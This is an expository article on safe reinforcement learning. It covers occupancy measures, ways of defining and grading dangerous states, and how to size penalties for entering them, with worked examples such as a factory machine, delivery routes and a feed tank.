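# Defining and penalising visits to dangerous states in safe reinforcement learning

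## How reinforcement learning describes states, visits and costs

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act so as to collect as much reward as possible. Engineers use it to train robots, game-playing programs and controllers for machinery. In safe reinforcement learning, the agent must also avoid dangerous situations (a robot arm may hit a person, a car may leave the road), or at least enter them rarely. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, define the goal as maximising cumulative reward while satisfying safety constraints "during training and deployment". Making that goal precise requires a way to describe which situations an agent enters and how often.

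### A machine with two states

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand. A factory machine has two states, good and worn, where a state describes the situation at one moment. At each step the operator, who is the agent, takes one of two actions, keeping the machine or replacing it, and receives a numerical reward. Keeping a good machine gives a reward of 1, but half the time the machine is worn by the next step. Keeping a worn machine gives 0.2 and leaves it worn. Replacing the machine gives −0.5 in either state, and the next step always starts with a good machine.

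States, actions, transition probabilities and rewards make up a Markov decision process, or MDP. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on how the machine got there. The modeller therefore has to include any relevant history in the state, such as the number of repairs if a machine wears faster after its third.

A policy π is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state, possibly at random. "Keep a good machine, replace a worn one" is a policy, and so is "never replace". Policies are compared by their return, which is the sum of the rewards each one collects. That sum may be infinite if the process never ends, so the reward t steps ahead is usually multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9 the weights 1, 0.9, 0.81, ... add up to 1/(1−γ) = 10, and at γ = 0.99 they add up to 100. The discount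 factor therefore acts as a soft horizon of about 1/(1−γ) steps. With γ = 0.9 and a good machine at the start, the replacing policy has an expected return of 5.34, the highest of any policy in this example, compared with 3.45 for never replacing.

### From returns to visits

The return says how well a policy does but not where it spends its time. For that there is the occupancy measure. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, a paper on agents that exploit flaws in their reward function, give the standard definition:

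μ(s,a) = (1−γ) E[ Σ γ^t 1{s_t = s, a_t = a} ]

The sum runs over all steps t = 0, 1, 2, …. The symbol 1{…} equals one when the agent is in state s and takes action a at step t, and zero otherwise, so the sum counts visits, giving later ones less weight. E is the average over all random outcomes. The factor (1−γ) scales the counts so that they add up to one over all states and actions, so μ gives each state-action pair's share of the weighted visits.

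Expected return follows from μ directly. The reward at step t equals the sum, over all pairs (s,a), of r(s,a) times the indicator for that pair, since exactly one indicator is on. Put that into the discounted sum, swap the order of the two summations, and what multiplies each r(s,a) is μ(s,a), up to the scale factor:

(1−γ) E[ Σ γ^t r(s_t,a_t) ] = Σ μ(s,a) r(s,a)

In the machine example, the discounted share of time under the replacing policy is 0.6897 in the good state and 0.3103 in the worn one. Weighting the rewards by these shares gives 0.6897 × 1 + 0.3103 × (−0.5) = 0.534. Dividing by 1−γ = 0.1 gives 5.34, which matches the policy's return.

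The derivation holds whether or not r is desirable. Suppose that a worn machine is a hazard, and that each step in the worn state has a cost of 1, recorded separately from the reward. The same formula then gives 0.3103/0.1, or about 3.1, as the expected discounted number of hazardous steps. Designers may also grade the cost by severity, or treat a single entry into some states as failure. The occupancy measure is widely used in safe reinforcement learning because expected reward and expected cost are both weighted sums of the same shares. Two policies with the same μ therefore have the same expected return and the same expected cost, even if their visits cluster differently in time.

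The factor (1−γ) is a common source of mistakes. Kushwaha and colleagues include it in their occupancy measure but not in their return, and then set the return equal to the sum of occupancy times reward. As written, the two sides differ by a factor of 1/(1−γ). This hardly matters for finding the best policy, but it does matter for setting a safety limit. At γ = 0.99, a limit of 5 on the discounted number of dangerous steps is the same as a limit of 0.05 on the discounted share of steps that are dangerous, so confusing the two conventions makes the limit wrong by a factor of 100.

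### Discounted, per episode, or in the long run

The discounted measure is only one way to average over time. Many tasks come in episodes, such as a delivery trip with a start and an end, and for these the natural measure is the plain share of an episode's steps that the agent spends in each state. Lee, Eysenbach and colleagues (2019) use this measure in *Efficient Exploration via State Marginal Matching*. They distinguish it from the stationary distribution, the long-run share of time in each state, which it approaches as episodes get longer.

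A distribution over states is stationary if one more step leaves each state's share unchanged. Under the replacing policy, the stationary distribution is two thirds good machines and one third worn. In one step, half of the good machines stay good and all the worn ones become good, so the share of good machines is again 1/2 × 2/3 + 1/3 = 2/3.

How much the three measures differ depends on the policy. If the machine starts in the good state, the share of time it spends in the worn state is as follows.

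| Policy | Discounted, γ = 0.9 | 10-step episode | 100-step episode | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace when worn | 0.310 | 0.311 | 0.331 | 0.333 |
| Never replace | 0.818 | 0.800 | 0.980 | 1 |

The choice barely matters in the first row. In the second, the machine eventually wears out and stays that way, so the long-run share is 1, while the discounted measure still counts the good steps at the beginning. *Sharp Convergence and Sample Complexity of Policy Mirror Descent for Average-Reward MDPs* (2026) makes the more general point that discounted occupancy gives each state at least (1−γ) times its starting probability, whereas the stationary distribution need not depend on the start. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives the condition for that independence. In a finite process under a fixed policy, the long-run shares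 always exist, and they are the same from every starting state if the policy leads into only one set of states that it keeps revisiting. A robot that can get stuck permanently in either of two pits fails the condition, and its long-run shares depend on where it began.

The main safety problem with discounting is that it gives less weight to later dangers. At γ = 0.9, a dangerous step at t = 90 has a weight of about 0.00008. At γ = 0.99, the weight is 0.40, so a collision at that step still counts for less than half as much as one at t = 0.

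The terminology is confusing because many papers, including *SEMDICE* (Lee, Sun and Abbeel, 2025), use "stationary distribution" for both the discounted measure, when γ is below 1, and the long-run average, when γ equals 1. *Average-DICE* (2025) extends the undiscounted version to episodic tasks by assuming that the agent restarts whenever an episode ends. Software does not always follow the formulas either. In *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) observe that popular algorithms such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) have a discounted objective but sample evenly from the collected steps, which amounts to using the undiscounted shares. They prove that the gap between the two distributions shrinks at least in proportion to 1−γ as γ approaches 1. They also prove that training still reaches the best return in small problems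 where the policy has a separate entry for every state. The mismatch is therefore often harmless for reward, but readers of safety results should still check which measure a reported cost uses.

The choice of average can even reverse a ranking. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point per step. A direct route takes 10 steps but leads through a crowd, where each trip carries a 1% chance that someone destroys the robot. A safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip and the safe route 80. But a destroyed robot makes no more deliveries, so the safe route has the higher expected total from the 23rd trip on. In the long run, a robot that always goes through the crowd is almost surely destroyed. The per-trip figure is an average over many robots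 that each make one trip, so it is of little use for judging how one robot will do over many trips.

### Danger while learning and danger afterwards

All of these measures describe a fixed policy, but during training the policy keeps changing, and the agent has to try actions whose results it does not yet know. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the simplest scheme, ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the action that currently seems best. With ε = 0.05 and episodes of 100 steps, the agent takes about five random actions per episode, even after it has learned the best action in every state. In a simulator, a bad action wastes some computing time, but the text notes that a real drone cannot crash thousands of times to learn.

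How often the agent visits dangerous states while it learns is a separate question from how often the finished policy will visit them. Research on reward has long made the same distinction. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, separates simple regret, the shortfall of the final choice from the best possible one, from cumulative regret, the sum of the shortfalls over the whole of learning. A method can do well on one and badly on the other, and the same is true of dangerous visits during and after learning.

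Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) write in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* that most algorithms that limit expected cost "ensure safety only at convergence" and may break the limit before then. They require the policy used in every training episode to have an expected cost within the limit, even though the agent does not yet know how its surroundings respond. Their method samples a number of models of the surroundings that are consistent with what the agent knows so far, and accepts a policy only if it meets a slightly tightened limit in each of them. They tested it on a remote-controlled race car that had to drive round an obstacle, measuring cost as the kinetic energy lost in collisions. Over three runs, the car stayed safe throughout and improved on the reward of its initial policy. A version that applied the limit only to the average of its cost estimates had higher costs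 during training.

To get that result, the researchers first trained the car on recorded drives. Their proof also assumes that at least one policy is known to be safe before learning begins. They argue that safe exploration is not a well-posed problem without some prior knowledge. The guarantee applies to expected cost per episode, so it permits some visits to dangerous states.

Experimenters can report danger during data collection separately from danger in testing. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) does so for its algorithm COX-Q on simulated robots that must move fast without crossing a speed limit. COX-Q is off-policy, meaning that it can learn from data gathered by a policy other than the one it is training. Its cost during data collection stayed near the permitted level, while the cost of the policy under test was well below it.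 For the on-policy methods in the comparison, which collect data with the policy they are training, the two costs are the same. On the humanoid robot, every baseline method had near-zero cost in both training and testing because none had learned to walk fast enough to reach the speed limit, so a low count of dangerous visits should be read alongside the reward.

### Three routes for a delivery robot

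An invented example lets us compare methods on the same numbers. A robot makes delivery trips of exactly 100 steps, and part of the site is a danger zone, such as a yard where forklifts work. Each step in the zone has a cost of 1. The zone never damages the robot and every trip starts afresh, so the complication of a destroyed robot does not arise. Return and cost are undiscounted sums over the trip.

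The robot can follow one of three policies. Route A has a return of 6 and never takes the robot into the zone. Route B has a return of 8 and keeps the robot in the zone for 2 steps on every trip. Route C has a return of 10 and, on each trip, a 5% chance of keeping the robot in the zone for 20 steps. Otherwise, the robot never enters the zone on Route C.

Two obvious summaries of danger are the probability that a trip includes at least one visit and the mean episode cost. For route C, the mean episode cost is 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.

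| Route | Return | Steps in the danger zone | Probability of any visit | Mean episode cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 8 | 2 on every trip | 1 | 2 |
| C | 10 | 0 on 95% of trips, 20 on 5% | 0.05 | 1 |

C is safer than B by both summaries. It also has the higher return, so anyone who goes by these figures will never choose B. Over a hundred trips, B spends 200 steps among the forklifts, two on each trip, while C spends about 100, all on roughly five trips. In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) object to expected cost because it counts rare severe events as equal to frequent mild ones. Whether C is the safer route depends on how much worse it is to spend twenty steps in the yard on one trip than two steps on each of ten, which neither column of the table measures.

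## Deciding which states count as dangerous

In the delivery example, the danger zone was already defined as a forklift yard, with a cost of 1 for every step inside it. On a real site, somebody has to draw that boundary, and an algorithm can limit only the dangers that somebody has marked. Researchers mark them in different ways. Some list forbidden states, some look for the point after which an accident is unavoidable, some assign higher costs to more dangerous states, and some have the agent learn from people's judgements of its behaviour.

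### States that end in failure

The simplest mark is a list. Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, call the listed states error states and write Φ for the whole set. An error state is terminal, which means that the episode is over once the agent enters it. Other terminal states, such as a goal, are harmless. The risk of a state x under a policy π is the probability that an episode starting at x ever reaches Φ:

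ρ^π(x) = P( x_i ∈ Φ for some i ≥ 0 | x_0 = x )

The risk is 1 in an error state and 0 in a harmless terminal state. In every other state, it depends on what the policy does next.

Reinforcement learning algorithms estimate expected sums, and a probability does not look like one. Geibel and Wysotzki get round this by adding an extra state, η, to which every terminal state leads. The move from an error state to η costs 1, and every other move is free. An episode that fails therefore pays 1 exactly once, and any other episode pays nothing. The total cost is a random variable that can only be 0 or 1, and the mean of such a variable is the probability that it equals 1. So, with c_i as the cost at step i and no discounting,

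ρ^π(x) = E[ Σ c_i | x_0 = x ]

Applying the penalty when the agent leaves an error state, rather than when it enters one, keeps the formula correct for episodes that begin in an error state. With a discount factor below 1, the sum can be lower than the true probability but never higher.

The designer has to know which states are failures, but not how the agent might reach them. The drawback is that ρ treats all failures as equally bad. If entering the forklift yard counted as failure and ended the trip, each route's risk would be the probability of entering the yard at all, regardless of how long the visit would have lasted. This suits an explosion better than a yard, where the length of a visit matters.

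### Danger and unpredictability

Much of the earlier work on risk in reinforcement learning defined risk as the variance of the return, or in terms of the worst returns a policy might produce, without reference to particular states. Geibel and Wysotzki object with the example of a chemical plant that may explode if its temperature or pressure exceeds some threshold. The return is the plant's yield, and they think it inappropriate to include the harm from an explosion in the same measure, above all when lives are at stake. A practical problem is that a large negative reward for exploding will generally steer the policy away from explosions but leave the operators not knowing how likely one still is.

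A simulated feed tank is a good test of whether a cautious policy with steady returns will usually be safe. The tank supplies a distillation column, and the agent controls the outflow. The column works best at an outflow of 0.8, so the reward at each of 16 steps is minus the squared difference between the outflow and 0.8. The inflow varies at random, and the tank's level must stay between 0.25 and 0.75.

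The policy that always chooses an outflow of 0.8 has a return of 0 on every run, which is the best possible return, with no variance. But it does not take the level into account. With average inflows, the level rises from 0.4 to 0.74 in four steps, and because the inflows vary, the chance that it is above 0.75 at that point is about 30%. Geibel and Wysotzki ran an existing risk-averse algorithm on the tank, with a parameter that ranges from risk-seeking to risk-averse. It found the constant-outflow policy, and changing the parameter made no real difference. They report a similar result in a small grid world, where a policy that headed for the error states as fast as possible had no higher variance than one that headed for the goals.

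A low-variance policy may therefore go straight into danger. The argument works because the reward in the tank does not depend on the level, and it would be weaker if an overflow also reduced the return. The tank example shows that the variability of the reward is a poor substitute for defining the danger, but not that variability is irrelevant to safety. Routes B and C differ in the variability of their cost, because one route's visits to the yard are spread more unevenly across trips than the other's.

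### Points of no return

A list of failures leaves out the states just before them, from which it may already be too late to avoid failure. *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, 2008) defines these states by working backwards from fatal transitions, which are those with a reward below a threshold τ. A state is supercritical if no policy can guarantee avoiding a fatal transition from it. A state is critical if it is not supercritical but at least one available action is fatal or may lead to a supercritical state. The remaining states are safe.

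Their simulated gas turbine has two state variables, fuel f and a humming h that can damage the machine. At each step the operator can raise the fuel by 0.05, lower it by 0.05 or leave it alone. With the new fuel level f′, the humming becomes

h′ = max( 2f′h, f′/5 )

so strong humming keeps growing as long as the fuel is above one half. The reward is 4f′² − ((h′ − f′/5)/5)², and a reward below −1 is fatal.

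The reward for arriving in a state does not always show that a fatal transition has become unavoidable. In a state with fuel at 0.9 and humming at 4, the reward on arrival is 2.66, more than twice the 1.166 per step that the best policy averages. If the operator cuts the fuel at once and again at the next step, the humming still rises to 6.8 and then to 10.88, and the rewards are 1.13 and −2.04. The second transition is fatal, and every other choice of actions also leads to a fatal transition by the second step.

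A drawback of defining danger through the reward is that higher output raises the limit on humming, even though the humming does the damage. Under the same formula, a transition becomes fatal once the humming passes about 5.4 at a fuel level of 0.2, but the limit is about 10.5 at a fuel level of 0.9. Geibel and Wysotzki warned against this mixing of yield and danger.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) keeps the backward reasoning but drops the reward threshold. The engineer lists the states that are violations. A state is irrecoverable if it is not itself a violation but every possible sequence of actions from it leads to one. The paper's example is a car that has not yet hit a pedestrian but can no longer stop in time. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can slow by 5 metres per second each second needs 40 metres to stop. If a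 pedestrian stands 30 metres ahead, the car hits them two seconds later at 10 metres per second, even if it brakes the whole way.

The agent finds irrecoverable states by predicting ahead with a learned model, so the engineer does not have to list them, which would require knowing how the car responds to its controls. For this to work, Thomas and colleagues assume that entering any irrecoverable state leads to a violation within H* steps. For the car, the time it takes to stop gives an upper bound on H*, which also appears in their formula for the size of the penalty. In their experiments on simulated running robots, where a violation was usually a fall, they predicted 10 steps ahead. Looking further would catch slower dangers, but prediction errors build up with every step. This kind of lookahead cannot detect a danger that takes thousands of steps to develop, such as corrosion.

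Both definitions depend on whether disaster is certain or avoidable with certainty, so they are poorly suited to random environments. In the grid world of Geibel and Wysotzki, 21% of moves go in a wrong direction, so an unlucky run of moves can carry the agent from any non-terminal square to an error state. All of those squares are therefore supercritical under the definition of Hans and colleagues, and the label does not distinguish a square beside the error states from one in the far corner, although the risk ρ does.

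Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, handle randomness by requiring recovery with high probability, and they define recovery in terms of one particular backup controller. A state is ε-recoverable if, with probability at least 1−ε, the agent can take its next intended action and the backup controller can then bring the system, within N steps and without leaving the safe set, to a region where that controller can keep it indefinitely. This is much easier to check than a claim about all possible actions, but it is also more cautious, because a state fails if only a more skilful controller could escape from it.

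### Degrees and kinds of danger

The cost used so far is 1 both for a robot that clips the edge of the yard and for one that stops beneath a raised fork. *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cen and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual options. The cost c(s,a) may be an indicator, equal to 1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere, or a continuous function of the distance to the boundary. There may also be several costs, c_1 to c_m, one for each kind of violation.

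*CRAX* (2026), a benchmark of standard test tasks, gives an idea of current practice. It uses binary costs for exceeding a speed limit, touching the ground with a restricted limb and leaving the permitted region. It uses a hinge cost for height, which is zero up to a threshold and grows above it. Hazards have either a binary cost for hitting a solid obstacle or a cost that grows as the agent moves deeper into a hazardous region.

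Grading the cost gives the agent more information, but it requires the designer to decide how much worse one violation is than another. If each step costs 0.1 per metre inside the yard, ten steps at a depth of one metre cost the same as one step at ten metres. A limit on the total cost relies on this equivalence, which few safety engineers could defend. Low and Kumar (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints*, see no reason why the numbers in a cost function should be easier to choose than those in a reward function, which are notoriously hard to get right. Separate cost channels, each with its own limit, avoid some of these comparisons. If the designer instead adds the costs of speeding and trespassing together, the robot can offset more of one with less of the other.

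### One step or the whole trip

A designer can also specify the states the agent is allowed to visit instead of those it must avoid. Goodall and Belardinelli build such a safe set from permitted ranges for each variable and regions bounded by linear inequalities, with obstacles excluded. When outcomes are random, the designer still has to define what "staying in the set" means.

Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, call a policy (1−δ)-safe for a set S₀ if

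P( s_t ∈ S₀ for all t ) ≥ 1−δ

They contrast this with a weaker condition from earlier work, which requires P(s_t ∈ S₀) ≥ 1−δ at each t separately. The difference can be very large. We can compare routes B and C with an imagined robot that independently has a 1% chance of being in the yard at each of its 100 steps.

| Pattern of visits | Chance of being in the yard, averaged over the steps | Chance of at least one visit per trip |
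|---|---|---|
| Route B: 2 steps on every trip | 2% | 100% |
| Route C: 20 steps on 5% of trips | 1% | 5% |
| 1% at every step, independently | 1% | 63% |

The imagined robot meets the step-by-step condition with δ = 0.01, but it enters the yard on nearly two trips out of three. Route C has the same average but enters the yard on one trip in twenty. The step-by-step figures don't show whether the visits are concentrated in a few trips or spread over many.

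People usually want the whole-trip condition, but it is awkward for learning because the probability of an entire trajectory is not a sum over steps. Paternain and colleagues therefore tighten the averaged condition until it implies the whole-trip one. For an episode of T+1 steps, they prove that an average probability of being safe of at least 1 − δ/(T+1) is enough. With 100 steps and δ = 0.05, the robot may spend at most 0.0005 of its time in the yard on average, or 0.05 steps per trip.

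*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) gives the inequality behind such approximations: the probability of at least one visit never exceeds the expected number of visits. Route C shows how large the gap between the two can be. It stays out of the yard on exactly 95% of trips, so it meets the whole-trip condition with δ = 0.05. But its expected number of steps in the yard is 1, twenty times what the tightened test allows. The test therefore rejects route C, along with any other policy whose visits are rare but long.

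The survey compares seven ways of writing a safety constraint, and some are stricter than either of these. One requires the total cost to stay under its limit with probability 1. Another requires the cost of every step to do so, with a limit that may change over time, as a speed limit does along a road. Goodall and Belardinelli work towards the whole-trip condition by giving each step a tolerance ε_t, with the tolerances adding up to the permitted ε. On a long trip, the tolerance for each step is therefore very small.

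### When the present state is not enough

So far, the present state has been enough to decide whether the agent is in danger. Low and Kumar study rules that also depend on earlier states. In one of their tasks, a simulated car may leave a safety zone briefly, but for no more than 15% of the past 20 steps, or three steps. A fourth step outside breaks the rule only if the other three fell within the same 20 steps. The car's position and speed may be the same whether or not the rule is broken, so a cost that depends only on position, speed and the present action cannot be right in both cases.

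As with the factory machine's repairs, the state has to include the missing history. For this rule, it would be enough to record whether the car was inside or outside at each of the previous 19 steps. Geibel and Wysotzki do something similar with a version of their tank controller whose only input is the time. An overflow is likely if the outflow has been zero at every step so far, but the time alone doesn't show whether it has. Adding the list of past actions to the state restores the Markov property, because the starting level is fixed and the actions contain all the other information available to the controller.

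By the last step that list has 15 entries, which makes learning harder. With a 10% chance of violation permitted, the squared deviation from the ideal outflow averaged 0.062, compared with 0.020 for a controller that could read the level directly. The second controller had better information as well as a smaller state, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference is due to the long history. A compact summary of the history is often preferable. *ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) adds a risk budget to the state, so the agent can choose actions based on how much expected cost it may still incur.

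Low and Kumar have the agent learn its summary of past behaviour. Their training data are stretches of behaviour, each labelled safe or unsafe as a whole, without showing which moment was unsafe. A stretch is unsafe if any part of it is. A recurrent neural network reads each stretch step by step, carrying forward a memory vector h, and estimates at each step the probability that the behaviour is still safe. The logarithms of these probabilities add up to the logarithm of the probability that the whole stretch is safe. One step with a very low probability is therefore enough to make the whole stretch count as unsafe, and the sum has the additive form that reinforcement learning needs. The policy also receives h, so it can act more cautiously after a near-violation.

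For each task, an agent trained without constraints generated about 400,000 trajectories, and a script with access to the true rule labelled them. The network then classified 97 to 99% of them correctly. With a target of 90% of trajectories obeying the rule, the full method learned safe policies on the main robot tasks. A version whose policy could not see h did worse on three of them but still decently on most, presumably because the present state often hints at the recent past. The training data limit what one can conclude, because no human team is going to judge 400,000 trajectories per task, and letting an agent freely break the rule to generate them is possible only in simulation.

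### Learning danger from people and from examples

People find it easier to compare two trajectories than to assign a cost to either. The Bradley–Terry model is the standard way to turn such comparisons into costs. It sets the probability that a person prefers trajectory 1 to trajectory 2 at σ(Ĉ₂ − Ĉ₁), where Ĉ is the learned total cost and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, point out that a model can rank every trajectory correctly and still get the average cost wrong.

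On Route C, for example, trips cost 0 or 20, with a mean of 1. A learned model that assigns the bad trips a cost of 2 ranks all the trips correctly but puts the mean at 0.1. If the permitted mean is 0.5, a policy that follows this route would appear to meet the limit, although its true mean cost is twice the limit. Li and colleagues argue that such underestimates are typical. Real costs have a heavy tail because one accident tends to lead to others (a robot that has hit an obstacle is likely to stay in trouble for a while), whereas the costs that Bradley–Terry models infer tend to be symmetrically distributed.

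Their remedy uses a second kind of label, which marks whether a trajectory was safe. The usual training loss pushes the learned cost of unsafe trajectories above zero, which they use as the threshold. They instead push it above a positive number δ (unrelated to the δ of the whole-trip condition) and call the gap between zero and δ a dead zone. For an unsafe trajectory, the loss changes from −log σ(Ĉ) to −log σ(Ĉ − δ), which pulls the cost upwards more strongly at every value of Ĉ. They prove that training from the same starting point then gives unsafe trajectories higher costs and the whole distribution a heavier right tail. On standard safe-learning benchmarks, their method did better than earlier ones on both reward and safety. The proof doesn't establish that the heavier tail is correct. That depends on δ, and a δ that is too large would make the agent needlessly cautious.

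An agent can also learn which states are dangerous from demonstrators that visit them. In *Avoidance Learning Using Observational Reinforcement Learning*, Venuto, Boussioux and colleagues (2019) trained demonstrators to walk into lava in small grid worlds, then gave the real agent a bonus for making its distribution of visited states differ from theirs. The agent needed only the states the demonstrators visited, not their actions or aims, and it learned faster than agents trained with standard methods. But the bonus also discourages the agent from crossing the harmless floor on the demonstrators' way to the lava, and it doesn't discourage visits to lava that no demonstrator reaches. When there were several lava cells, the experimenters therefore trained a separate demonstrator for each, which they could do only because they already knew where the lava was.

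### Dangers nobody listed

All of these definitions can fail by leaving out a dangerous state. Suppose the delivery site also has an open loading dock that nobody listed as dangerous, and route A runs along its edge. Route A still has a cost of 0 and a risk of 0, and it is (1−δ)-safe for every δ, because these measures cover only the yard. Neither more training nor a stricter limit would give the agent a reason to avoid the dock.

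One response is to treat unfamiliar states as dangerous. García and Fernández (2014), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, start with a controller that is safe but not very good, and store the states it has visited. A new state has risk 0 if it lies within a distance θ of a stored one, and risk 1 otherwise. Nobody has to list the error states, and the agent does not have to enter one to learn that it is bad. The robot would stay away from the dock if none of the stored trips had gone near it. The weak point is the distance measure, because with a large θ, a position over the edge could get risk 0 if it is half a metre from a stored position on the floor.

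Demonstrations of safe behaviour lead to a similar rule, with the added ambiguity of why experts avoid a state. If they never drive through the yard, it may be forbidden or just a detour. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, note that different sets of constraints can explain the same demonstrations. Methods in this area commonly look for the smallest such set, which may omit a real prohibition that did not affect the demonstrated behaviour.

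An alternative is to estimate the probability that each step belongs with the demonstrated ones, and to multiply these probabilities over the trajectory. Papadopoulos and Vouros find this both too strict and too lax. A single unfamiliar step can rule out a whole trajectory, and even 100 steps at 0.99 each give a product of only 0.37. Yet a high enough reward can make a path attractive even if its steps score only about 0.5. Their algorithm, SafeQIL, judges steps one at a time. States that resemble the demonstrations earn the task reward, other states bring a penalty, and training limits the estimated value of unfamiliar actions by comparing them with the nearest demonstrated ones. An agent that leaves the demonstrated states can therefore still learn that returning is worthwhile.

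When the agent can observe costs but does not know the cost function in advance, it can learn the function and estimate its own uncertainty about it. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) extends its safety guarantee to this case by planning with a pessimistic version of the learned cost. The extension requires the true cost to be smooth enough that observations at one point carry information about nearby points. A cost that jumps abruptly at the edge of a dock does not meet this requirement. The agent also needs a cost signal. If no sensor registers the dock as a hazard, the observed cost there is zero, and the agent's uncertainty about that cost shrinks with every safe pass.

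Learned definitions can also fail after training. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) warns that constraints fitted too closely to the training environment may not carry over to a new one, and finds very little work on generalising them to unknown or partly observed environments. For example, a robot that learned to avoid the yard by its yellow floor markings will drive into the yard at another site if the markings there are white.

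## Setting a penalty for entering a dangerous state

Once a designer has marked the dangerous states, the simplest way to keep an agent out of them is to subtract a penalty from its reward whenever it enters one. The agent still maximises a single sum of rewards, so the learning algorithm stays the same and the designer only has to choose the size of the penalty. If the penalty is too small, the agent will still enter dangerous states when doing so earns more reward overall, while a penalty that is too large may make it learn slowly or give up on the task.

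### Weighing reward against risk

Geibel and Wysotzki combine the risk ρ, the probability of ending in an error state, with the expected return V in one score:

ξV^π(x) − ρ^π(x)

The weight ξ is zero or positive. At ξ = 0 only the risk counts, so the best policy is the one least likely to fail. As ξ grows, the return matters more, until the risk only breaks ties between policies with equal returns.

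For any ξ above zero, maximising ξV − ρ is equivalent to maximising V − ρ/ξ, because dividing a score by a positive constant does not change which policy scores highest. The second score is the ordinary return with a penalty of 1/ξ for entering an error state, so a weight of ξ = 0.5 is the same as a penalty of 2. This equivalence holds only if return and risk use the same discount factor. At γ = 0.9, a penalty inside the reward loses 88% of its weight if the failure is 20 steps away, whereas an undiscounted risk counts that failure in full.

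The advantage of the weighted form is that it comes with a method for choosing the weight, ξ. The designer sets the largest acceptable risk, ω, and the agent first learns a policy for ξ = 0. If even this policy exceeds ω in some state that matters, the limit is probably unattainable. Otherwise the agent raises ξ in small steps, relearning each time from its previous estimates, and stops when the risk in one of the states that matter exceeds ω. The agent keeps separate estimates of return and risk, so the operators of the chemical plant would know how likely an explosion still was.

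Geibel and Wysotzki tried the search on their 6×6 grid world, where the left column and the bottom row, 11 squares in all, are error states. One goal is right beside the error states and the other is in the opposite corner. Reaching either goal earns a reward of 1, with γ = 0.9, and moves go wrong with probability 0.21. They set the risk limit at 0.13 when starting from any square outside the error states.

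The minimum-risk policy met the limit everywhere, with a mean value of 0.442 over the starting squares. From some squares it headed for the distant goal although the dangerous goal was closer. The policy with the highest return, shown for ξ = 4, had a mean value of 0.46 but exceeded the risk limit in two squares next to the error states. The search stopped at ξ = 0.64, at a policy between these two that met the limit in every square. Meeting the limit reduced the return only slightly here, since even the minimum-risk policy's return was only about 4% below the best.

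In that run the reward was discounted and the risk was not, so ξ did not correspond to any fixed penalty. A second run used a discounted risk for learning and the true risk for deciding when to stop, and it produced the same policy. In the second run, a weight of 0.64 is equivalent to a penalty of about 1.56. A designer probably could not have derived that penalty from the limit of 0.13 without running the search. The method is a heuristic. It considers only deterministic policies, and with unequal discount factors it might oscillate instead of settling, although it did settle on this grid.

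### Calculating a sufficient penalty

A designer who wants to avoid failure altogether can calculate a sufficient penalty in advance. Thomas and colleagues do this for deterministic environments in which a violation follows within H steps of entering an irrecoverable state. In their model, an agent that commits a violation stays in that state and receives a reward of −C at every step from then on.

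The calculation compares the best that can happen after an unsafe action with the worst that can happen after a safe one. At best, an unsafe action brings the maximum reward r_max for H steps and −C for ever after. The discounted sum is

[ r_max(1 − γ^H) − Cγ^H ] / (1 − γ)

After a safe action the agent can stay safe for ever, and even at the minimum reward r_min it then collects r_min/(1−γ). The penalty is large enough if the first quantity is below the second. Multiplying both sides by 1−γ and solving for C gives

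C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max

For rewards between 0 and 1, the condition gives these values.

| γ | H | Smallest C, per step | Total penalty, C/(1−γ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10 | 0.11 | 10.6 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 0.65 | 65 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.87 | 18.7 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 193 | 1,930 |

In the first row, an agent on its way to failure can collect at most 9.56 in discounted reward over ten steps. The total penalty of 10.6 starts after those ten steps, so discounting reduces it to 9.56 and the two cancel out. Any larger penalty makes failure worse than staying safe and never earning any reward.

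In the last row, a penalty that begins 50 steps ahead is discounted to 0.5% of its nominal weight, so it has to be about 200 times as large as the rewards it cancels. The factor 1/γ^H grows exponentially with the delay between the point of no return and the failure, and it grows faster when γ is lower. It increases tenfold with every 22 steps of delay at γ = 0.9, and with about every 229 steps at γ = 0.99.

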